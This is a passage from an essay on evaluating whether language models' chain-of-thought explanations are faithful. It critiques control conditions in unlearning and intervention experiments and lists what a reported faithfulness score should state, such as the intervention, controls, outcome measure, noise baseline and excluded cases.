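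Each trained model is compared with the untrained one. A model trained on pairs of chains chosen at random would be a better comparison, because it would show how much of the gain comes from extra practice on the same kind of question. The unlearning score needs another control, because erasing irrelevant sentences can also change answers.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, supports using faithfulness measures as training objectives anyway. The proposed test changes the factors in the prompt that a chain of thought presents as decisive, then checks whether the model behaves as the chain implies. A model can pass by describing its behaviour more accurately or by changing its behaviour to match the description. The second way also makes the explanation faithful if the stated factor now really determines the answers.

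This defence works only if the match extends beyond the changes used in training, so the best evidence is improvement on a different kind of intervention. Transfer from the damage tests to unlearning is such evidence, and it would be fairly persuasive if it still appeared once the missing controls were added.

### What a faithfulness score has to come with

A bare statement that "60% of the explanations were faithful" can't be interpreted. The problem isn't confined to written explanations. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a LessWrong post about circuits (the parts of a model that supposedly carry out a task), identifies six ways in which experiments that disable parts of a model often vary. It finds that faithfulness scores for three circuits are highly sensitive to such details. A usable report of a score would state at least the following:

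- **The intervention.** This means exactly what changed and where. "Replaced with filler" isn't enough if one "..." and a long row of them give 0.786 and 0.561. Zaman and Srivastava describe their cut both as keeping the first third of an explanation and as truncating one-third, and only a printed example shows that they kept a third. For activations, the report should name the layer and the source of the new values.
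- **The controls.** The report should include the result of the same procedure with a change that shouldn't matter, such as a harmless rewording, an irrelevant sentence to unlearn or randomly chosen training pairs.
- **The outcome measure.** Readers need to know whether the score is yes-or-no or graded, whether it keeps the direction of the change, and how it treats ties. For free text, they also need to know what counted as the same answer.
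- **The noise baseline.** This is how much the outcome varies when nothing relevant changes, along with the number of questions and the range that chance alone would produce. A diagnosticity of 0.54 is clearly above chance with 1,000 pairs but not with 200.
- **The cases left out.** One excluded run was enough to create an apparent advantage for parametric training. Unlearning tests also skip every question on which the written reasoning changed the answer.

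For example, in the experiments by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, "36% of LLaMA-3 8B's chains were faithful" would become "On four multiple-choice datasets, using only questions where the direct and reasoned answers matched, unlearning at least one step changed 36.3% of answers, while unlearning irrelevant sentences of similar length changed 22.1%."

It also helps to report more than one kind of test and to keep their scores separate. In the dispute over hints, Zaman and Srivastava similarly warned against relying on hint tests alone. Averaging the scores would hide cases like the training on inserted mistakes, where one measure of faithfulness rose while another fell.
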